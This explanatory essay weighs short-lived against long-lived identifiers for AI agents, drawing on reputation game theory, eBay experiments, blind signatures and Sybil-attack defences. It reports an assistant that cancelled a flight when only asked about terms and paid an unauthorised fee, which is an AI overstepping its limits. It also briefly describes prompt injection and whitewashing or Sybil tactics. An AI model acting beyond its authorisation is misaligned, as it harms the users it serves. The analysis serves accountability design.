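# How long an AI agent's identity should last: privacy, reputation and accountability

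## What an agent's identifier names and what its lifetime changes

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone by acting outside its own conversation, such as by searching websites, sending messages or spending money. The businesses and people it deals with tell it apart from other agents by its identifier, such as a name, a number or a cryptographic key. Some identifiers last for a single task and others for years. A short-lived identifier makes it harder to follow an agent, and the person behind it, from one place to the next, while a long-lived one lets others judge the agent by its past conduct and refuse to deal with it. Designers of online markets, connected cars and secure websites faced this choice before designers of AI agents did.

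### One bad booking, three lifetimes

For example, a traveller might ask an agent to book a flight and a hotel room. The agent works only for this traveller and shows its identifier to every business it deals with. The hotel's page responds slowly, so the agent keeps retrying and ends up booking twelve rooms. The hotel charges the traveller's card and turns other guests away, while eleven of the rooms stand empty.

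If the identifier lasts for that one task, the hotel can see that a single agent made all twelve bookings and can cancel them together. It cannot find out whether the agent did the same to a competitor last week, and it will not recognise the agent next week. The traveller can match the identifier against the account history kept by the operator, the company that runs the agent. An investigator also depends on that history, because only the operator knows which customer was using the agent. Once the operator deletes the entry, the investigator can no longer link the identifier to a customer.

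If an identifier lasts a month, two hotels that compare records can discover that they dealt with the same agent, and an investigator can collect several weeks of incidents before asking the operator for anything. The traveller can also check whether charges from other businesses that month came from the same fault. But an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site can compare their records just as easily as the hotels can.

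If a traveller's AI agent had a permanent identifier, a hotel could look up years of the agent's conduct before accepting its first booking. The traveller could point to the agent's long clean record when disputing a charge, and an investigator could find out whether a fault was new. But the same record would be close to a diary of the traveller's movements and purchases.

Mistakes of this sort already happen. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays users' complaints about Instinct, an assistant that takes instructions by text message. One user asked it for a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight. Another paid a $200 fee for a restaurant table he had not authorised. After the assistant flooded the reservation platform Resy with booking attempts, Resy temporarily suspended the user's account, presumably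 because that account was the identifier it could act against.

### What an identifier can name

How much an identifier's lifetime matters depends on what the identifier refers to. For example, a hotel that blocks one identifier may shut out one traveller or several million people.

| What the identifier names | In the booking | Who feels it if the hotel blocks that name |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that chooses the next step | Users of every product built on that network |
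| Agent software | The assistant as a product, with its tools and memory | All customers of that product |
| Instance | The one running copy that handled this trip | Nobody, once the task is over |
| Operator | The company that runs the assistant | All of the company's customers |
| Principal | The traveller on whose behalf the agent acts | The traveller, whichever agent comes next |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in the table. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance roughly as one user's session with its history, so asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that what looks like one agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models, and that agents can copy themselves, split and merge. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify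 an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports from a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force that engineers had not always separated the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy of it. If an agent starts a subagent to handle the hotel while it deals with the airline, it is unclear which of the two the hotel should know about.

An agent's operator and its principal used to be the same party more often. A search engine's crawler works for the company that runs it, but Lee points out in *The age of agents* that a bot's owner is no longer the only one who directs it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, explains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that the server now deals with an intermediary and the user is no longer visible to it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*,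 the company wants sites to be able to recognise the agent and its operator, and to hold the user accountable as if the user had visited directly. That requires at least two identifiers per visit, which need not have the same lifetime.

An identifier can also have a credential and a reputation record attached to it, and each can have a different lifetime from the identifier. A credential is a signed statement that its holder may act or has some property, for instance that this agent may spend up to $900 on the traveller's card. It usually has an expiry date, and the issuer, the body that checked the holder and signed the statement, may revoke it sooner. A reputation record is the stored history of conduct or ratings under an identifier. An agent could keep one identifier for ten years and renew its credential every hour. It could also take a new identifier for each task while the operator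 keeps every complaint under the customer's account for five years.

Two identifiers are linkable for an observer who can tell that they belong to the same party, and otherwise unlinkable. In the last example, the operator can link every task, but the hotel can link none. Designers can also limit where an identifier is used instead of how long it lasts. Cloudflare, for example, offers websites Hashed User IDs, which it makes by running each username through a cryptographic function separately for each site. A site sees the same string each time a user visits, so it can act against a single abusive account behind a shared agent, but two sites that compare their lists should find no match.

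People can abuse identifiers by whitewashing, which means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. The agent that held twelve rooms could do this to book again without the hotel recognising it. People can also mount a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identifiers at once to pass for many parties. For example, thirty apparent travellers controlled by one party could each take the two rooms the hotel allows. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite a person who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts. Lasting names discourage whitewashing if a replacement is hard to get. Where names are free, honest newcomers are distrusted too. Making names last longer doesn't help against a Sybil attack, because one party can still hold thirty permanent accounts.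 The service has to limit how many each party can obtain.

### Four jobs of oversight

Holding agents to account involves attributing an act to whoever is responsible, recognising repeated conduct, excluding an offender, and deterring misconduct. Attribution requires the least of the identifier. An identifier that was valid for only ten minutes is enough if somebody keeps the record linking it to a customer. That record has to be kept after the identifier expires, which Chan and colleagues compare to the requirement that financial institutions retain their files for set periods.

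To recognise repeated conduct, someone must link separate acts to the same agent. The hotels can do this themselves if the agent shows them all the same name. Otherwise, they can send their complaints to an operator that can connect the agent's different names, but then much depends on whether the operator wants to find a pattern in its own product's conduct.

Excluding an offender requires an identifier that the offender cannot discard and that does not also cover innocent parties. Cloudflare concedes that its usual response to an attack, blocking all further requests from the source, could shut out every honest customer of an agent platform. Some businesses accept that outcome. In November 2026 United Airlines barred unauthorised third-party agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing accounts, according to a CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans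 AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). The airline objected to the agents' access to customers' personal information and payment details. Such a rule requires no record of individual agents, and a careful agent cannot earn an exception by behaving well.

A penalty deters those who can foresee it and act differently. An instance that ends with its task has no future bookings to lose, so the expected penalty has to fall on its operator or principal. For this purpose, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", in which someone authenticates a person or company and links that identity to the agent or its actions. The hotel doesn't need to see the identity. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it under set conditions, much as internet providers give subscriber details to criminal investigators. Short-lived identifiers can therefore coexist with deterrence,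 but only if the intermediary keeps the links, and those records will attract thieves and governments.

### The privacy case for changing names

Flanagan begins with the reasons for identifying agents, including liability, security and better service, and notes that they call for different information. For some of these purposes, Flanagan writes, "You may not even need to identify" the agent. A hotel can know which software is contacting it without knowing whether that software is allowed to book a room, and it can verify the permission without learning who granted it.

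Flanagan worries most about the person behind the agent. Someone may use an agent to cope with inaccessible websites, manage an illness, look for affordable housing or seek a new contract without alerting current clients. Ordinary web tracking might show that this person visited several airline sites. The agent's instructions could show much more, such as the need for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a given sum and gets the traveller to a job interview that their employer must not hear about. No single business needs all of this information, but if the airline, the clinic and the recruiter see the same identifier, they can combine their records and learn the person's aims and limits as well as their purchases. Flanagan adds that the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent may make it possible to link these records even when nobody set out to identify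 the user.

Experiments support the concern. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines what a remote server can infer from an agent's requests without seeing the user's conversation. The researchers generated user profiles with 17 known attributes each, had agents perform tasks for them with tools from 25 servers, and collected 67,950 records. The requests could reveal attributes that the users had not explicitly disclosed. Rotation, the regular replacement of identifiers, would not have hidden the contents of those requests.

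Linking scattered records by their contents is also becoming cheaper. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, it matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers' median estimate of the time a human would need to compile a dossier was 30 hours. Rotating identifiers removes the easiest way to match two records, a shared key, but an observer who has dates, destinations and a home town may be able to match them without one.

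Rotation also hides nothing from the operator. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine conversational AI services and found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with persistent user identifiers. A traveller whose agent gives each hotel a new identifier gains little privacy if the operator sends the whole itinerary to an advertising company under a persistent one. The security argument for rotation, that a stolen credential is of little use once its task is over, does not depend on how the operator handles customer data.

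### Identifiers for instances

Chan and colleagues (2024) start with the smallest of these units, the instance. Their proposed ID consists of an identifier and attributes that the ID contains or links to. The identifier has one part shared by all instances of a system and another part unique to each instance. They tentatively suggest that the attributes include the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

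How long an instance ID lasts depends on the rules for issuing IDs. A new chat gets a new ID. A saved session that the user reopens keeps its old ID, because earlier incidents and context may explain what it does next. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. An instance ID may therefore last minutes or, for an assistant that runs continuously, years. An operator that keeps a table of accounts can always link IDs to a user, and others can follow any ancestor links the ID exposes to them.

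Chan and colleagues describe three hypothetical uses. In one, an agent that gathers recommendations across many services malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum could revoke the agent's access token, but the agent would move on to the next site. If all the forums report the same ID, the operator can recognise the pattern, shut the agent down and notify its user. In another, a trusted third party checks an agent's history for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads, and adds a certificate to the ID. The certificate gives those who deal with the agent some assurance, but the checker has to be allowed to read the whole history.

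The last use is investigating fraud. A user directs an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates subagents, perhaps with several operators. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the ancestor links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the ID may only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing operators that don't issue them, unless the telephone company requires one before connecting a call.

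The risks they list grow the longer an ID lasts. An identifier alone reveals nothing about its user, but the times and details in an incident report may, and an attacker or a government could obtain the operator's table of accounts. Outsiders could log an ID wherever it appears, as they do with browser cookies. An instance that stays active for long would expose its user's preferences, and advertisers or political campaigns could then try to steer the instance. Chan and colleagues later added that leaked logs could help attackers pick out valuable targets and find the websites an agent visits often, which are the best places to plant a prompt injection. A forged or stolen ID could also lead people to accuse an innocent user.

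People who would rather do without an ID may also have no real choice if trustworthy agents come to deal mainly with other agents that have one. The 2024 proposal therefore recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and suggests that services slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

The links between instances are also easy to break. A user can copy an old conversation into a new session, giving the new instance the old one's context but not its record of incidents. To catch this, an operator would have to check a user's sessions for similar inputs. Chan and colleagues think this intrusion may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

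## When anyone can change names for free: the Friedman and Resnick game

Long before AI agents existed, people escaped bad records just as easily by opening new accounts. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to work out how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can change names for free, and who bears the burden.

Friedman and Resnick quote a 1998 newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and in the next one she claimed to be dying of AIDS. After a similar hoax in a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, the members had a coordinator check that everyone was such a parent, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.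 Friedman and Resnick use their game to quantify this suspicion of people who have done nothing wrong.

### The rules of the game

In each round, chance sorts the players into pairs. Both players in a pair choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

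A player always earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets zero points instead of the one point they would each get by cooperating. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that reserves rooms at three hotels and abandons two of them is defecting, and so is a hotel that sells the same room twice.

After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. A player therefore stays for 1/α rounds on average, or ten rounds if α is 0.1. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. But before each round, any player may take a new name for free, and the others can't tell that player from a newcomer.

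Players also sometimes do the opposite of what they intended by mistake, with a small probability ε, for instance by pressing the wrong key or losing the connection mid-game. With the same probability, a player accidentally loses their name. A few malicious players would have much the same effect. The measure of success is the average payoff per player per round, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

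### Punishing one player or punishing everyone

If players keep the same name for their whole stay, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round if still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Without mistakes, a player therefore gains nothing on average by breaking the rule as long as α is at most one half. With occasional mistakes and α below 0.3, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε.

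If α is above that limit, a player has too little to lose even under a fixed name. Penalties for a single-task agent therefore have to fall on its operator or principal.

If players can change names, the mild rule fails. A player can defect, drop the name and come back as a newcomer, and under the rule everyone cooperates with newcomers. Repeating this earns 2 points per round as long as the others follow the rule.

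The players could instead threaten to punish everybody, with all of them defecting for ever after a single defection by anyone. Changing names doesn't help a player escape this punishment, so without mistakes nobody defects and the average payoff is 1. But the first accidental defection ends cooperation permanently, so with any error rate above zero the long-run payoff is 0. A milder version, in which everyone defects for a few rounds and then starts cooperating again, can survive very rare mistakes but fails in large populations. If 10,000 players each err once in a thousand choices, they make about ten mistakes every round, so the punishment would never stop.

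### Making newcomers pay dues

The rule Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does survive mistakes. Two veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects, which gives the veteran 2 points and the newcomer −1. A random public signal determines the rounds in which veterans defect. Players defect against any name that has broken the rules, so a rule-breaker does best to take a new name and pay the dues again.

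Such customs exist outside the game. Traders of Magic cards expected the partner without a reputation to send his card first. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, but ship to an established buyer at once.

The dues have to be just high enough to make cheating pointless. In a large population without mistakes, a veteran who defects against another veteran gains 1 point. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still there in the next round, now as a newcomer. Suppose veterans exploit newcomers in a share q of rounds. In such a round the cheat loses 2 points on meeting a veteran, by getting −1 instead of 1. On meeting a newcomer the cheat loses 1 point, because a veteran would have taken 2 points from that newcomer. Newcomers make up a share α of the population, so the expected loss is

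(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α).

Setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). If α is 0.1, q is 1/(0.9 × 1.9), so veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings.

The cost to the community follows from the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 2 points between them, while a cooperator and a defector earn 1, so each defection destroys one point. A player picked at random is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), and then defects with probability q. The average payoff is therefore 1 − α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to 1 − α/(2 − α). For α = 0.1 it is about 0.947. The same formulas give the cost at other rates of turnover:

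| Share leaving each round (α) | Average stay in rounds | Meetings in which veterans exploit newcomers | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 0.857 |

Over a whole stay, a player loses about half a point in all three cases. With α at 0.1, newcomers lose slightly more than one point on average in their first round and recover about half of it later by exploiting others. High turnover lowers the average payoff per round because players spread the loss over fewer rounds.

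The dues also penalize people who want privacy. The whole community can see everything a player does under one name, and the only way to separate new actions from old ones is to start again under another name. Someone who changes names to escape a stalker faces the same dues as a cheat.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other rule could avoid most of this loss. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. They defined the "stable value" as the highest average payoff that any equilibrium can sustain as the error rate shrinks towards zero, in a population so large that somebody still errs in almost every round. The stable value is 1 when names are fixed and 1 − α/(2 − α) when players can change them for free.

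In the proof, veterans must on average earn enough more than newcomers that no player gains by defecting and returning under a new name. Having veterans defect against newcomers creates that gap with the least loss of total payoff, because each defection raises the veteran's payoff as it lowers the newcomer's. Slow starts, in which newcomers deal only in small sums until they have a record, do worse because the value that newcomers forgo goes to nobody.

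Veterans could welcome newcomers unless a veteran misbehaved in the previous round. This works perfectly in a small group without errors. In a large group, some veteran has nearly always erred, so newcomers still face dues in almost every round and the improvement is negligible. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still treats dues as an inherent loss to the community when names are easy to replace.

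The theorem assumes that α is below 0.3, that players cannot choose their partners, and that the public record is complete and accurate. Real ratings are less reliable. eBay's founder once urged users to post negative feedback, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting it in return.

### A new name in every round

In the game so far, players may change names, but honest veterans keep theirs because a good record spares them the dues. If a rule instead forced everyone to take a new name every round, nobody could recognise anybody, which game theorists call anonymous random matching. Players would then have no standing to protect and no reason to cooperate. Friedman and Resnick report in a footnote that Friedman had shown the stable value of this game to be 0.

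With α at 0.1, the best stable payoff is thus 1 if names are fixed, 0.947 if players may change them, and 0 if they must. Players therefore lose about 5% of the benefits of cooperation if they can discard their names, and all of the benefits if they can't keep one. The footnote also describes an exception in which mistakes vanish before the population grows large. Players can then sustain cooperation by contagion, where each victim of a defection starts defecting too and the harm eventually reaches the player who defected first. This could work in a small group that almost never makes mistakes.

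The zero applies only to names that nobody can link. The operator in the booking example could still link a customer's one-task identifiers and close the account after repeated complaints. The game has no operator, court or payment company that could do this.

### How people treat newcomers

*Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems* (Wibral, 2015; first a 2014 discussion paper) used a laboratory experiment in Bonn to test whether people behave as the theory predicts. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer and a seller started with 10 units of play money each. The buyer could send any part of their money to the seller, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller decided how much to send back. The buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad, and everyone changed partners.

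The 288 participants played in three kinds of market, each with eight sessions of twelve people. In the first, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In the second, they could erase their ratings before any round and appear as a "new player". The third had no ratings. A few people joined late, in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so a buyer who saw the label could not be sure whether the seller was new or had erased their ratings.

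| | Fixed ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount buyers sent | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

Trust and honesty both fell when sellers could erase their ratings. Buyers refused to send anything in 15% of rounds, up from 8% when ratings were fixed. The statistical evidence is moderate, because a gap in trust this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if erasing made no difference. But a second version of the experiment, in which buyers only chose whether to buy and sellers whether to ship, showed the same pattern. Buyers bought from new sellers 96% of the time when ratings were fixed and 52% of the time when sellers could erase them.

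Real newcomers suffered for what other sellers had done, as the theory predicts. Only 10% of the "new" sellers in the erasable market were genuine newcomers. These newcomers gave buyers an average return of 40%, while sellers who had erased their ratings gave −10%. Buyers could not tell the two groups apart and sent "new" sellers an average of 4.88, compared with 7.38 when ratings could not be erased.

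The dues in Wibral's experiment were lower than the theory predicts. In equilibrium they are high enough that nobody whitewashes, but Wibral's sellers erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could. They had good reason to, since a seller with one more bad rating than good ones received only 3.29. When ratings could be erased, sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 per round and those with mostly good ones 18.39. When ratings were fixed, the two groups earned about the same. Buyers bore the entire loss. They would have done better to send new sellers nothing, but may have sent something out of decency.

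eBay gives an idea of the dues in a real market. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards whose positive ratings outnumbered the negative ones by more than 2,000. The dealer made up pairs of similar lots. A random device decided which lot of each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names, with the same service for both. In the 198 pairs that the researchers analysed, 63% of the lots under the old name sold and 56% of those under the new ones. They estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

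That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may reflect personal loyalty, because the dealer's earlier customers were more common among the bidders on his usual name. The dues lasted longer than the single round in the game. The researchers could not detect the gap narrowing as the new names collected up to 17 positive ratings over twelve weeks.

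In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings each and compared them with three clean ones over 35 pairs. The names with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and the clean ones 46%, and buyers' willingness to pay did not differ measurably. At the time, eBay showed only a net score beside each lot, the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. The researchers suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details, which would explain why the negative ratings had little effect.

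### Charging for names

A community could replace the dues with an entry fee for every new name. A cheat would have to pay it again after each defection. If the organiser shares the fees among the existing players, the group as a whole loses nothing. But people who expect to leave soon would never earn their fee back, and the payments might tempt others to stay after losing interest. The organiser can remove that temptation by keeping the money or giving it to charity.

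The fee still shuts out people for whom money is tight. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which α is 0.1 and losing a unit of money hurts a wealthy player a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee deters the wealthy player only if it is above about 111 units, because it must outweigh a gain of 1 point when each unit is worth 0.01 points to that player and there is a 90% chance that the player will still be there to pay. Each unit is worth a full point to the poor player, and a lifetime of perfect cooperation is worth only 10 points, so any fee the poor player would accept is far too small to deter the wealthy one. A fee per agent would raise the same difficulty where large companies and private hobbyists run agents in the same market.

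A bond is easier on honest players than a fee, because each newcomer deposits money, which later designs call a stake, and forfeits it only for misconduct. However, an honest person with little money still has to raise the deposit. Someone also has to judge what counts as misconduct, for instance whether an agent that booked twelve rooms was abusive or merely faulty. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because they need no central authority to make such judgments, and internet users often distrusted central authorities. Some later work supports bonds, including *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models AI agents that build up a reputation and then abandon it.

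### One permanent name per community

Friedman and Resnick favour "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which leave honest players almost no worse off. An intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier in each community, or "arena", and never replaces it. People may still use ordinary names, but other players defect against anyone who does. Choosing the identifier therefore commits a player to staying recognisable. Players can then go back to the mild rule of punishing an offender for one round, newcomers owe no dues, and the stable value returns to 1. The remedy works for rich and poor players alike.

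The sanction now falls on the person who misbehaved, even though nobody in the community knows who they are. If all the health support groups had formed one arena, the woman with the invented illnesses could have disrupted only the first one.

An intermediary that kept a list of who holds which name could leak it or hand it over. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) describes a method, devised for digital cash, that makes the list unnecessary. Suppose a player seals a letter containing her new name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks who she is and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.

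Small numbers can illustrate the digital version, although real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. Suppose the intermediary publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Anyone can check one of its signatures by cubing it, dividing by 33 and looking at the remainder.

1. The player creates a pair of keys for her new name. The public key is the number 5.
2. She picks a random number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. She multiplies 5 by 8 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends this 7 to the intermediary in a request signed with the key of her true identity.
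3. The intermediary checks that she has no name in this community yet and records that she is getting one. It raises 7 to its secret power of 7, divides by 33 and sends her the remainder, 28.
4. She divides 28 by her random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the intermediary's signature on her new public key.
5. She shows the other players 5 and 14. They cube 14 to get 2,744, divide by 33 and find a remainder of 5, so they know that the signature is real.

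The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. Any other valid public key could have produced the same 7 with a different random number, so the intermediary cannot use its records to connect the player to the name. *RFC 9474*, a 2023 specification of the method by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, lists Google's VPN and Apple's Private Relay among its uses. It also cites a proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person who obtains a given number of signatures cannot use them to produce an additional one. A limit of one name per person depends on this guarantee. Because the intermediary cannot see what it signs, it would also need a separate signing key for each community. Otherwise, a player could use one community's signature in another.

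The timing can still reveal who a player is. If one person requests a name at ten o'clock and an unfamiliar name appears in the community two minutes later, the intermediary can guess whose it is. Friedman and Resnick advise players to wait a random length of time before using a new name. In a community that gains one member a month, the wait would have to be very long.

The scheme also requires everyone to start with a key tied to a true identity. A cheat could borrow other people's keys, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to refuse to lend them. For an AI agent, the true identity would have to be its operator's or principal's, since a program can be copied at will. Each arena can have only one intermediary, unless several share their lists of who already has a name. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the intermediary's position, fixing the price and speed of service by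 contract, and auditing the holder regularly.

How much privacy people lose depends on how broad an arena is, which could be eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies, all of eBay or every auction site on the internet. A broad arena provides more history for judging someone, and a bad reputation follows its owner to more places. But a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name. A traveller's agent could use one name with all hotels and another with all pharmacies, so that hotels could warn each other about the agent without learning about the traveller's prescriptions. Later anonymous credentials can also hide the link between visits to the same site.

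### Verified pseudonymity

*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) applies this reasoning to harassment and fake accounts on online platforms. Under verified pseudonymity, an issuer privately confirms that a participant is a distinct person or holds some credential, and the public sees only a lasting pseudonym. In the paper's model, people misbehave if they gain more than they expect to lose later. The expected loss rises with the chance of detection, the price of a new identity, and how much more good standing is worth than a newcomer's standing.

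Newcomer dues widen that difference by leaving newcomers worse off. Makridis would instead give people in good standing privileges that they cannot sell or move to another account, such as access to verified-only forums or a vote on the rules. A person could also delegate a limited credential to an AI agent, with a budget and an expiry date. Serious misuse by the agent would then damage that person's standing.

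Makridis contrasts this with South Korea's real-name law, which required large websites to verify users' identities before they could post and to keep the verification data for months. Comments declined, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts fell substantially, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. The case counts against making websites collect everyone's legal identity, but it does not test verified pseudonymity. Makridis presents no new data on verified pseudonymity and proposes field experiments to study it.

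Mistakes become more serious when a name is hard to replace. Someone whom a platform wrongly excludes cannot easily start again, so Makridis calls for stated reasons, appeals and penalties that expire. People who lose their keys can also lose a reputation built over years if the platform refuses to restore their standing. But if it issues replacements too readily, cheats can report a lost key whenever they want a clean record.

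## One party behind many names: defences against Sybil attacks

Friedman and Resnick's permanent names work only if an intermediary makes sure that nobody gets two. Many networks have no such intermediary, so their members have to judge whether thirty names belong to thirty parties. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that they cannot do this in a large network. He was writing about file-sharing networks, which keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. If one party runs all of those machines under different names, it can still destroy the file.

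### Telling parties apart by testing them

Douceur assumed that every message arrives within a known time, that attackers cannot jam the network, and that nobody can break the cryptography. These conditions favour the defenders, but members know each other only through messages signed with keys, and anyone can create more keys.

The only direct evidence that two names belong to two parties is that together they complete a task too big for one. A member could announce a test and accept only the names that reply within a short window, which strains the connection of a party replying under many names. It could make each name store a large block of random data and later ask for excerpts. Or it could send each name a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and almost none to check. In Douceur's version, the solver looks for numbers to combine with the tester's random number so that a hash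 of the combination ends in a set number of zeros, and each additional zero doubles the work.

Douceur then showed in four steps how an attacker gets around such tests:

1. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. A party with 100 times that member's resources can therefore pass as 100 parties.
2. If the tests take place at different times, even a weak attacker can pass any number of them. It uses its whole machine to pass under one name, then uses the same machine again for the next.
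3. Members could accept names that others vouch for. But if 50 vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets 50 names past the tests can have them vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. Honest vouchers also fail if they don't coordinate their tests. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and a name needs 50. An attacker with one ordinary machine divides them into 20 groups of 50 and takes each group's test in turn under a different name. It ends up with 20 names, each with 50 honest vouchers. A network that can tolerate a third of its names being hostile can then tolerate only one sixtieth of its parties being hostile.

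Without a central issuer, members could tell parties apart only if they all had nearly equal resources, tested all names at the same moment, and required more vouchers than there are failures in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network. More than twenty years later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the vulnerability of such networks to the lack of admission control and of a trusted authority.

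### Names that arrive one at a time

The second step matters most for how long a name should last. A market that admits agents as they arrive never tests them all at once. Suppose its entrance puzzle occupies an ordinary machine for one minute. If solving it makes a name valid for 30 days, one machine can accumulate 43,200 valid names. If the name lapses after an hour unless its holder solves a new puzzle, the same machine can maintain only 60.

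Honest agents have to solve the new puzzles too. With hourly tests, each agent spends a sixtieth of its computing time on them. To limit an attacker with one machine to ten names, the tests would have to use a tenth of every honest agent's computing time, and an attacker with 100 machines would still have 1,000 names. However frequent the tests are, an agent can keep its name for years and renew only the credential showing that it passed.

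Storage is an exception, because data stored for one name takes up space that another name can't use. The tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data and drop any name that fails to produce them, which eventually exposes an attacker who passed at first. But the test is only useful if it fills most of a member's disk. Douceur suggested storing useful data, encrypted differently for each member, instead of random data.

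### Why a universal score can't be Sybil-proof

Members could look at who endorses whom instead of testing names. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman showed a limit of this approach for symmetric measures, which Traupman describes as those whose scores stay the same when the names are relabelled. Such a measure, for example a count of positive ratings, gives nobody a special position.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric measure can stop people from improving their rank with fake names. Suppose Cora has the highest score in a network. An attacker creates a fake name for every member, including Cora, and copies all the endorsements between them. The real network and the copy differ only in their labels, so a symmetric measure must give Cora and her copy the same score. The attacker controls that copy and therefore ties for the highest score. A measure that gives everyone the same score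 is immune to this attack, but it doesn't help anyone choose whom to trust.

Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which an attacker needs only one extra name, rather than a whole replica, to defeat any symmetric measure. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search ranking, is a practical example. It scores a page by how often someone following links at random would visit it. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that a page can often triple or quadruple its score by exchanging links with one partner page and linking to nothing else, because the random visitor then keeps coming back.

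The replica does not help the attacker if the hotel computes scores by starting from itself and the agents it has dealt with. The attacker can create a twin of the hotel, but trust can reach the fake names only through a link from someone real.

### One link and a hundred names

A small network shows the difference. A hotel endorses two booking agents, A and B. Both endorse agent C, and B also endorses M, an attacker's agent. No one else endorses M. The attacker then creates 100 more names that all endorse M, and M endorses each of them in return.

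| How the hotel scores agents | C, before and after | M, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of endorsements | 2 → 2 | 1 → 101 |
| Random walk from any name | 0.56 → 0.03 | 0.32 → 0.82 |
| Random walk from the hotel | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| Maximum flow from the hotel | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

The random walks use Hopcroft and Sheldon's measure. A walker follows endorsements at random, with a 15% chance of stopping before each step, and an agent's score is the probability that the walker reaches it. Starting from the hotel, the walker chooses B half of the time, and from B it chooses M half of the time. It continues through both steps with probability 0.85 × 0.85, so M scores 0.18. The fake names cannot change this score, because the walker can reach them only through M. But if the walk may start from any name, 100 of the 105 possible starting points after the attack are fake names,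 and all of them lead to M.

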